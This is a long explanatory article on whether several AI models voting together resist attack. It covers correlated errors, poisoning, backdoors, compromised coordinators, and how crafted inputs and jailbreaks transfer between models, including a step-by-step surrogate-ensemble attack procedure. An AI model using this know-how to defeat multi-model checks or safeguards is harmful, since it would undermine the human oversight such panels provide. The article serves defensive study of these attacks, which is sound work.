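# How attackers can break agreement among several AI models, and whether diversity prevents it

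## What is a consensus of AI models, and what does it take to break it?

In a consensus of AI models, several models answer the same question, and a system acts on an answer only if enough of them give it. Together the models form a panel, and each one is a member. Engineers build panels because a single model makes mistakes that are hard to predict, and a second or third model will often make different ones. A panel meant to stop attackers as well as catch accidental errors is a consensus defence. It relies on the assumption that whatever fools one member will not fool the rest.

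Several organisations already use panels or have tried them. Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, ran a trial with 24 financial institutions in which language models read corporate-action announcements, such as notices of dividends and mergers. According to PostTrade 360's *Costly corporate actions come under scrutiny in Chainlink's initiative*, software validated the outputs of several models and sent the confirmed results to Swift, the banks' messaging network. The models agreed nearly 100% of the time, but this figure measures agreement, not accuracy, and *Sibos 2025* is Chainlink's own account of the project. In content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a majority vote of three language models on whether material breaks a policy. In the two policy areas tested, the vote came within 1.8 and 0.6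 points of a single trained human reviewer on F1, a score that balances missed violations against false alarms. Microsoft Copilot has a looser version called Model Council, which runs GPT and Claude models on the same research question and summarises where they agree and diverge, but leaves the decision to the reader.

### How a panel reaches a decision

A company that wants to check whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable before anyone relies on it can ask another language model to act as a judge, or it can ask several. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes a procedure for using several. The software sends the same request to an odd number of models, each of which replies separately. It extracts a verdict from each reply, since a judge usually writes some text around its decision. It then combines the verdicts into one result using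 an aggregation rule, in this case a majority vote. If the share of models that gave the winning verdict is below a preset threshold, the software flags the case for a person to review.

The threshold is the number (or share) of members that must support an answer before the system accepts it. On a panel of five, a simple majority means three and unanimity means five. If no answer reaches the threshold, the panel abstains, meaning it gives no answer. Maloyan's procedure instead returns the majority verdict along with the flag. Some designers use the split to grade confidence. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), three matching verdicts count as high confidence, two against one as medium, and a three-way split as low.

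In ordinary use, abstaining when its models disagree raises a panel's accuracy but lowers its coverage, the share of questions it answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured both for a panel of four models from different families. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the panel was right 73.4% of the time when it had to answer everything. When three of the four models had to agree, it answered 71.8% of the problems and got 88.8% of those right. When all four had to agree, it answered 53.4% and got 92.5% of those right. Accuracy was lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where even unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time.

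Unanimity can also be rare. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), five judges labelled 243 samples of AI agents' behaviour and were unanimous on just 86, so a panel that required unanimity would have abstained on nearly two thirds. The unanimous labels matched the reference on 84 of the 86. On the 140 samples with only a majority, the best single judge matched the reference 60.7% of the time.

### Why agreement should count as evidence

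The usual argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 published a theorem about juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Assume that

- the voters' errors are independent, so that learning that one voter is wrong does not change the probability that another is;
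- every voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half.

Then a larger group (with an odd number of voters) is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows without limit. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted towards the right answer, and with more tosses, it is less likely that most of them come up wrong.

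A worked case gives a baseline for later comparison. Take five members that each err 11% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong if three, four or all five of them err, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.11³ × 0.89² + 5 × 0.11⁴ × 0.89 + 0.11⁵ ≈ 0.0105 + 0.0007 + 0.00002 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. (The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four members are wrong.) Voting has cut the error rate by a factor of ten, and nine such members would bring it down to about 0.14%. Arithmetic of this kind appears in commercial proposals too. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that five agents with a 5% error rate give a wrong majority 0.11% of the time. They work for Lyzr, which has an interest in the answer, but they are explicit about what they assume. Errors are independent and rarer than one in two, and members that err do not converge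 on the same wrong answer. They also model errors as accidental, and say that this is what allows them a smaller panel than hostile members would require.

An attacker tries to make each of these assumptions false, but independence is doubtful even without an attacker. The Stanford entry explains that voters who see the same evidence, or who learned to reason in the same way, will tend to be right or wrong together even if they never communicate. Language models share many such influences. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of over 350 of them in which two models agreed about 60% of the time when both erred.

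The theorem's condition on competence is easier to overlook, because a member's average error rate can hide a kind of case on which it is nearly always wrong. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* tested 14 language models as validators of feedback. They recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Suppose nine in ten items are valid. Such a judge errs on about 4% of the valid items and 75% of the invalid ones, or 11% overall, the same as a member of the baseline panel. Yet if five of these judges err independently on invalid items, the majority will pass an invalid item about 90% of the time. When members are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority worse.

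Condorcet's result concerns cases that arise by chance, but an attacker chooses the cases and supplies only bad ones. The Stanford entry gives the example of a judge who is right about most cases but wrong about most of those in which a seemingly honest witness is lying.

To test real panels under attack, Maloyan used a search program that rewrote a text over up to 1,000 queries until the judge changed its verdict or shifted its score by at least two points. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that work) was 73.8% against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Against mixed panels of three, five and seven models, the rate fell to 39.4%, 26.8% and 19.3%, with margins of error of roughly six points either way. Maloyan acknowledges that Condorcet's theorem cannot explain this large improvement, because the theorem requires models that are right more than half the time, and under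 attack Gemma-3-4B is right only about 26% of the time.

Something else must also be protecting the panel. Of the five models that Maloyan attacked individually, the most resistant was Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, which was fooled 42.9% of the time. Five members fooled independently at that rate would give a false majority about 37% of the time, which is worse than the 26.8% observed. Maloyan hypothesizes that an attack tuned to one model works only partly on the others. If so, the panel was protected because the attacker aimed at one member, and the 19.3% is a poor guide to how often an attack tuned against the whole panel would succeed.

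### False consensus and forced abstention

An attacker may try to cause either a false consensus or a forced abstention in a panel. In a false consensus, enough members agree on the output the attacker wants that the system acts on it, for example by approving a harmful answer or sending a false payment notice. In a forced abstention, the attacker makes the members disagree so that the system gives no answer. Any wrong answers will work for this if they differ enough to prevent a consensus.

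Raising the threshold for agreement makes a false consensus harder to produce but an abstention easier to force. If a panel has *n* members and requires *t* of them to agree, an attacker needs *t* members to produce a false consensus. If all the members would otherwise agree, the attacker needs *n* − *t* + 1 to force an abstention, so the two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. The table gives both numbers for the baseline panel of five on a yes-or-no question, along with the results of the same thresholds when nobody is attacking and each member errs independently 11% of the time.

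| Members that must agree | Members to turn for a false consensus | Members to turn for a forced abstention | Wrong answers, no attack | Abstentions, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | not possible, one side always has three | 1.1% | none |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.07% | 9.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.002% | 44% |

Under unanimity, an attacker who can sway a single member can make the whole panel abstain. The harm depends on how the system handles abstentions. If they go to human reviewers, an attacker can overload the reviewers. If the system lets an item through whenever its judges disagree, forcing an abstention has the same effect as forcing a false consensus and takes less effort. Unanimity also abstains on 44% of ordinary questions in this example, so an operator might not notice a few more abstentions. More elaborate rules than vote counting also rely on abstention when the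 models differ too much. One such rule is consensus sampling, which weighs how probable an output is under several models.

### What the attacker may control

How hard it is to subvert a model in the panel depends on what the attacker can access. In the simplest case, the attacker writes all or part of the input. A panel gives no protection at this point because every model receives the same text, and text built to fool one model may also fool another, which is called transfer. The attacker may know how the models work internally or, as in Maloyan's experiments, may only be able to send queries and read the replies.

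An attacker can gain access much earlier by planting material in the training data, which is called poisoning. This can change a model's behaviour before anyone has put it on a panel. The planted behaviour may be a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Backdoors are hard to find afterwards. In a 2023 competition that Maloyan entered, the best search recovered inputs that set off the hidden behaviour almost every time, but these inputs scored 0.17 for how well they matched the planted triggers, compared with 0.14 for random guessing.

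Many systems also let their models search the web or a company's documents. Anyone who can edit these sources can insert false information, or an instruction that a model may follow as though it came from the user. If all the models read the same page, an attacker can reach all of them with one edit.

The attacker may instead control a member outright, and so not need to fool it. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of models run by different parties, in which some models are malicious and some honest models run on devices that an attacker has taken over. The attacker can choose how a compromised member votes and, if members rate one another's answers, can make it give dishonest ratings.

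A consensus also depends on the software that passes the question to the models, reads their verdicts and counts them. Luo and colleagues point out that a central coordinator like this is a single point of failure. An attacker who controls it can report any result, regardless of how the models answered, so diversity among the models doesn't prevent this attack.

Short of seizing the coordinator, an attacker has three main routes to enough votes:

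- **Shared design.** Members from different companies may have similar architectures and training methods, or may have learned from the outputs of the same older model (distillation), and Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, argue that such common origins can leave otherwise distinct models open to the same attacks.
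- **Shared data.** Material planted in one dataset or reference source can influence every member that trains on it or looks it up.
- **Combined attacks.** An attacker who can corrupt two members of five through their data, and fool a third with a crafted input, has a majority that neither method would have supplied alone.

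## Do different models fail together even when nobody attacks them?

The case for panels rests on the assumption that members err independently. Software engineers made the same assumption in the 1970s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system acts on the majority's output. If the versions fail rarely and independently, two of them will almost never fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s, Airbus used a pair of separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used another pair for signalling around Gothenburg.

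The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all the programs. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

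Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. They concluded only that voting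 may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failing programs made the same error, computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

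Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the overlap in failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. This fits Brilliant, Knight and Leveson's (1990) conclusion that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce correlated failures.

Voting still helped by removing mistakes that programs made alone, but it left many of the shared ones. Across every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of all single-program failures, and any two reliable programs outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, close to the 429 on which programs failed together.

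### How uneven difficulty produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together without anyone copying anyone else. Consider everyone who might have written the program. For an input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose version would fail on *x*. Now pick two versions at random. On that input each fails with probability θ(*x*), independently of the other, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that the program meets in use, this gives

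P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability under independence, and the variance is the amount added to it. The variance is zero only if θ is the same for every input that occurs in use. Independence therefore requires all those inputs to be equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

The baseline panel from the previous section had five members that each erred 11% of the time. Suppose that θ is 0.05 on 90% of inputs and 0.65 on the other 10%. The mean is still 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.11, but the variance is 0.0324, so two members now err together 4.45% of the time instead of 1.21%. The majority of five errs on about 0.12% of the easy inputs and 76% of the hard ones, which comes to

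0.9 × 0.0012 + 0.1 × 0.765 ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8%, seven times the rate under independence. The table repeats the calculation for other panel sizes.

| Members | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, uneven difficulty | Majority wrong on the hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 65% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 7.8% | 72% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 7.8% | 76% |
| 7 | 0.39% | 8.0% | 80% |
| 9 | 0.14% | 8.3% | 83% |

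Beyond five members the panel gets slightly worse, and its error rate approaches 10%, the share of inputs that most members get wrong. Differences in difficulty can have a large effect even when no input is that hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when the inputs have a plausible spread of difficulty.

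An attacker can choose to send only hard inputs, on which the panel of five is wrong 76% of the time, ten times its average rate. Measuring the correlation between members' errors on those inputs alone would not reveal the problem. In this example, each member's chance of error, θ, is 0.65 on every hard input, so θ does not vary across them and the members err independently.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

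In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Gradient Institute cites this study of over 350 models, but the 60% agreement figure comes from only one of its datasets, the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, agreement was lower, at 42.3%, but most of those questions have nine wrong options, and random choice would give only 12.7%.

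After controlling for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added a further 8 points on Hugging Face, where developers publish the models' designs. Accuracy made a larger difference on HELM. The regression predicts agreement of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

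Better models thus make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes coincide. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examined a similar trade-off earlier in conventional software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

Even without an attack, models sometimes agree on the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. With random guessing, the most popular wrong option would have drawn about 23% of the models. Its actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote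 of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

When institutions all rely on the same model, or on models that decide alike, the same people can lose out everywhere. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of this agreement may be legitimate, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low with every firm.

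The same difficulty affects any comparison of answers, because two accurate models will often agree simply by both being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

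CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones, whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options have an expected agreement of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative CAPA means they agree less often.

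Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises as models become more capable. They also tested nine models as judges and found that, even after controlling for the accuracy of the judged model, each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Kim and colleagues observed one way this happens. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. If several judges on a panel share the mistake, they will all approve the answer.

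### Are the questions hard, or are the models alike?

Both papers passed peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, but their baselines treat all questions as equally hard. If some questions are too hard for nearly every model, the models will fail together more often than expected from their average accuracy, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, even if they have nothing else in common.

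In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a study from the website Future Shock, Zinner (2026) argues that this accounts for most of the overlap. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between models was 0.498. After Zinner used a statistical model to adjust for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, or practically zero. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 between model families remained after the adjustment.

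The study is not peer-reviewed, and Future Shock has not released enough material to regenerate every analysis from raw data. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. CAPA and the residual correlation are different measures, so the fall from 0.498 to −0.018 can't be used to calculate exactly how much of the agreement is due to difficulty.

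However, academic researchers have found much the same thing. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), a preprint that shares an author with the Kim paper, reanalysed the leaderboards Kim and colleagues used. Adding question difficulty to the baseline sharply reduced the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

Jo and colleagues do not take this as proof that the models are independent. The difficulty of a question isn't known in advance, so the analyst has to estimate it from how many models get the question wrong. If the models all share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the correlation the analyst is looking for. Jo and colleagues tested this by estimating difficulty from OpenAI's models alone. The correlation between those models almost vanished, then reappeared as the researchers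 added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

On the Hugging Face data, they found that models clustered more by developer and model family than by subject matter, and concluded that some monoculture exists there. On HELM, they could not tell whether models failed together because the questions were hard or because the models were alike.

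The cause of shared errors matters for choosing a remedy. If a question is hard for any system, a differently built model will probably miss it too, but if the errors come from shared training, such a model might get it right. The cause matters much less for a panel that already exists. In the worked example, the members err independently on any given input, so no dependence remains after adjusting for difficulty, yet the majority is still wrong seven times as often as it would be if errors were independent overall. Jo and colleagues also estimated difficulty separately for each answer option, so their adjustment can count the pull of a tempting wrong answer as difficulty, even though that pull can produce a false consensus.

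*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in practice. The preprint tested small models on rough numerical estimates. For a given question, repeated answers from one model were almost uncorrelated, but different models missed the same questions in the same direction. Their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Across four sets of results, combining the models reduced the shared error by a factor of 1.0 to 1.65, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of 2.8 to 3.9. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than the rest, and Zinner likewise found that clusters of failures hardly matched which developer made the models. Buying from several vendors may therefore add less independence than it appears to.

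A test by the security company Echo seems to suggest the opposite. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three open-source projects for security flaws. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 candidate flaws remained. Only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and 100 were found by a single model.

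This is a vendor's study in the trade press, and Mitchell doesn't report how much one model's findings vary from run to run, so some of the divergence may be chance. The study also measures shared discoveries, not shared errors. For 100 of the 121 candidates, two of the three models missed the same flaw, so a team that accepted only what at least two models reported would have discarded all 100. The result is good evidence for pooling the findings of several models, but not for requiring them to agree.

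### Shared mistakes and shared weakness to attack

All of these studies measure errors on questions that nobody designed to fool the models. A panel's resistance to attack depends on inputs that may never occur in ordinary use, and those inputs contribute nothing to the measured correlation. Suppose θ is 0.11 on every ordinary input, so that the five members err independently and no benchmark finds any correlation. An attacker who can construct a single input with θ of 0.9 will still get a wrong majority on that input 99% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's condition for independence ignores inputs with zero probability in use because they don't affect average reliability, but an attacker can still send them.

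The two quantities can also differ in the other direction. A misconception shared by all the models leads them to one particular wrong answer, which may not help an attacker who wants them to approve a fraudulent payment. The attacker may have to craft an input to get that approval, and if Maloyan's hypothesis is right, a text tuned to one model may work poorly on another even if both miss the same exam questions.

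In the one direct comparison in Zinner's study, the models failed together 4.3 times as often when the input contained severely conflicting instructions as when it did not (uncertainty range 3.4 to 5.9). Zinner presents this as evidence that such an input can make models fail together, not as an estimate of how often this happens in deployed systems. The direct way to measure shared weakness is to build an attack against one model and count how many others it works on.

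## Can one crafted input fool many different models?

Researchers first tested this on image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) found that a slightly altered picture built to fool one classifier often fools others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives Zou and colleagues (2023) as the best-known case for language models. Zou's team optimised a string of text against Vicuna, an open model, and added it to harmful requests sent to four models from three companies (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2). A score for harmful and useful answers rose by around 24% on these four models.

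One crafted input can fool several different models. The success rate ranges from near zero to near 100%, depending on the kind of attack and on what the models have in common.

### How an attacker builds the input

An attacker who cannot see inside the target works on stand-ins, called surrogates. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe the procedure for a target that the attacker can't even query:

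1. Collect data like the target's and train a surrogate on it. (With language models, the attacker can usually download an open model instead.)
2. Work out which small changes to the input would increase the surrogate's error the most.
3. Make those changes, and repeat until the error stops growing, without exceeding a limit on the total change.
4. Send the finished input to the target.

With several surrogates, the attacker looks for the altered input *x*′ that gives the largest value of

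*w*₁ *L*(*f*₁(*x*′), *y*) + *w*₂ *L*(*f*₂(*x*′), *y*) + … + *w*ₙ *L*(*f*ₙ(*x*′), *y*), subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

Here

- *x* is the original input and *y* is the correct answer to it;
- *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the *n* surrogates, so *f*₁(*x*′) is the first surrogate's output on the altered input;
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as an output gets further from the correct answer;
- *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are weights that set how much each surrogate counts (with equal weights of 1/*n*, the sum is the average loss);
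- ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the distance between the altered input and the original, and ε is the largest distance allowed.

To get one particular wrong output, as a false consensus usually requires, an attacker replaces *y* with that output and minimises the sum instead. The limit on changes also depends on the material. For a picture, ε keeps the change too faint for a person to notice. Malware must still work after the alteration, so Demontis and colleagues let the limit be any set of permitted changes. In Zou's attack, the attacker may only add text after the request.

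The previous section used θ(*x*) for the share of models that fail on an input *x*. An attacker who optimises against many surrogate models is in effect searching for an input with θ close to 1, using the surrogates as a sample of the models.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), nearly a decade of research has not produced a widely accepted explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations of why they transfer between models, each with some evidence.

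Demontis and colleagues explain transfer through gradients. The gradient of a model's loss gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, and how steep the rise is. Let *g* be the target's gradient and α the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. If the change is small enough for the loss to behave like a straight slope, an attack of size ε built on the surrogate raises the target's loss by about

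ε × ‖*g*‖ × cos α.

An attack built directly on the target would raise the target's loss by ε × ‖*g*‖, so cos α is the fraction of that increase that transfers. Half of it transfers when α is 60 degrees, and none when α is 90 degrees.

In experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's. The steepness of the target's gradients, ‖*g*‖, also mattered, however alike the two models were. A target with steep gradients is easier to fool with an attack built on almost any surrogate. Simple surrogates often worked better than complex ones, because a complex model's loss is irregular and the search for an attack can stop at a peak that no other model shares.

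This account leaves open why two separately trained models should have aligned gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the training data. They call a feature of the input useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Some useful features are not robust. These are faint patterns that people don't notice but that help distinguish one class from another. Ordinary training leads a model to use any useful feature, so models trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust ones, and an attack that reverses those features will work on all of these models.

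To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures slightly until a standard classifier put each one in a chosen wrong class. They relabelled each picture with that wrong class, so to a person the whole dataset looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained on these pictures still did well on normal ones, so the alterations must have carried patterns that really do identify the classes. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant model used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a fairly resistant classifier, including with architectures other than the original model's. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some that do not exploit such features. But if they are right about the main cause, differently designed models trained on the same data may rely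 on the same fragile patterns.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared models' internal representations. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers sent 10,329 jailbreak attempts (33 strategies applied to 313 harmful requests) to each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and collected ten responses to every attempt. To measure how similar two models were, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped.

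Jailbreaks were more likely to transfer when they worked strongly on the first model and when the two models were similar. In every highly similar pair, strength on the first model was a good predictor of transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so low similarity does not guarantee protection. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When Angell and colleagues increased similarity by distillation on harmless answers, transfer also rose, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer and not just correlated with it.

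*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that training data affects a model's vulnerability through superposition, the tendency of neural networks to store more features than they have dimensions. The features overlap, so changing one disturbs others. Correlations in the training data constrain how the features are arranged, and the arrangement determines which small changes do damage. In artificial test cases, attack transfer between models rose from 5% to 98% as their feature arrangements converged. The paper presents superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

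These explanations can fit together. Models trained on similar data may learn similar features, arrange them similarly and so end up with similar gradients. The gradient account predicts when an attack will transfer, and the other three help to explain why the gradients are similar. However, most of the evidence for this combined explanation comes from small classifiers and artificial cases. For large language models, the best evidence is Angell's, which covers only three families of open models.

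### When attacks do not transfer

The clearest failures of attacks to transfer between models involve vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on more than 40 such models, using pictures optimised to make a model answer harmful requests. The pictures always worked on the models they were optimised against but had little or no effect on any others, even those that shared an image component or underlying language model with the attacked model.

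Optimising an attack against eight models at once broke all eight but did not help it transfer to any model outside the group. Partial transfer appeared only between near copies. When two models started from identical parts and differed only in some additional training data, an attack built for one raised the other's rating for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built for. An attack optimised against eight near copies of the target worked almost as well as one optimised against the target itself, except when the target was trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image attacks are impossible, only that they largely failed to find them despite serious efforts.

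Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues have since proposed an explanation that distinguishes between changing a model's input and changing its internal representation of that input. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same function, but the second stores its internal values in a rotated coordinate system. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. But a change to the internal values that is designed to damage the first network points in an arbitrary direction in the second. If the rotation is random and the representation has *H* dimensions, the fraction of the effect that carries over has an average size of about √(2/(π*H*)). For *H* = 4,096 this is about 1.2%, and half the time the change pushes the second network's output the opposite way.

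They argue that text is a true input to a vision-language model, while a picture acts more like an internal change. A connecting layer translates the picture into the language model's internal values, and each model learns its own connecting layer. They tested this on 16 vision-language models of the kind Schaeffer had used, optimising a string of text against two of them and trying it on the other 14. A single string succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the target, and there were signs that it worked better on models with the same underlying language model. Text attacks could therefore transfer between the same kinds of model that had resisted transferred pictures.

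I think the explanation fits the results well, but whether a picture really counts as an internal change is a matter of interpretation.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that breaking eight models at once took about as many optimisation steps as breaking one. An attacker who can download every member of a panel can optimise an input against all of them directly, without relying on transfer from other models.

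Models also differ widely in how well they resist attack. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* covers a test, published by Cisco in May 2026, of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. When the attacker could continue the conversation after a refusal, the success rate ranged from about 8% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on cut Grok's rate roughly in half. These results show that a strategy that works on one company's model may do poorly on another's. Because the attacker could adapt to each model's replies, however, the test did not measure how often one fixed input would fool several models.

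### Why a varied set of surrogates helps the attacker

An attack built on one surrogate can fit that model's quirks too closely to work on others, much as a machine learning model can fit its training examples too closely to work on new data. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) develop this comparison into a theory in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They treat the surrogates as training examples and the models that the attacker has never seen as test data.

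They define the transferability error of an input as the gap between two average losses, each taken over all the models the attacker might face. One is the highest average loss that any permitted input could cause, and the other is the loss that this input causes. For a squared loss, they split the second quantity into two parts:

average loss = loss of the average prediction + variance of the predictions.

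They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Since both reduce the transferability error, they advise attackers to choose strong surrogates that differ from one another.

This measure suits an attacker who wants to maximize average damage, but a panel decides by counting votes. Suppose the correct output is +1 and any negative output is a wrong vote. If two models both output −0.5, the average loss is 2.25 and both votes are wrong. If they output −1.5 and +0.5, the average prediction is the same, but the variance adds 1 to the average loss, raising it to 3.25, and only one vote is wrong. Greater variance can therefore improve an attack by Yao's measure while making it worse at getting the models to agree on a wrong answer.

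A second result more directly supports using diverse surrogates. Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the transferability error that tightens as the number of surrogates grows and as their parameters depend less on one another. An attacker can learn more about how an unfamiliar model will behave from ten different models than from ten near copies, which provide little more information than one model. The basic version of the result assumes that the surrogates and the target come from the same family of possible models, and an upper limit does not predict how often a given attack will work.

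The experiments support the advice to use many surrogates better than the advice to use diverse ones. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small image classifiers of six designs and used up to 18 of them as surrogates in a single attack on a larger network. The attack succeeded more often as they added surrogates. But on one of the three datasets, the diversity term was about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability term, so it hardly affected the result. They also added one type of network first and a second type later, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from the effect of numbers.

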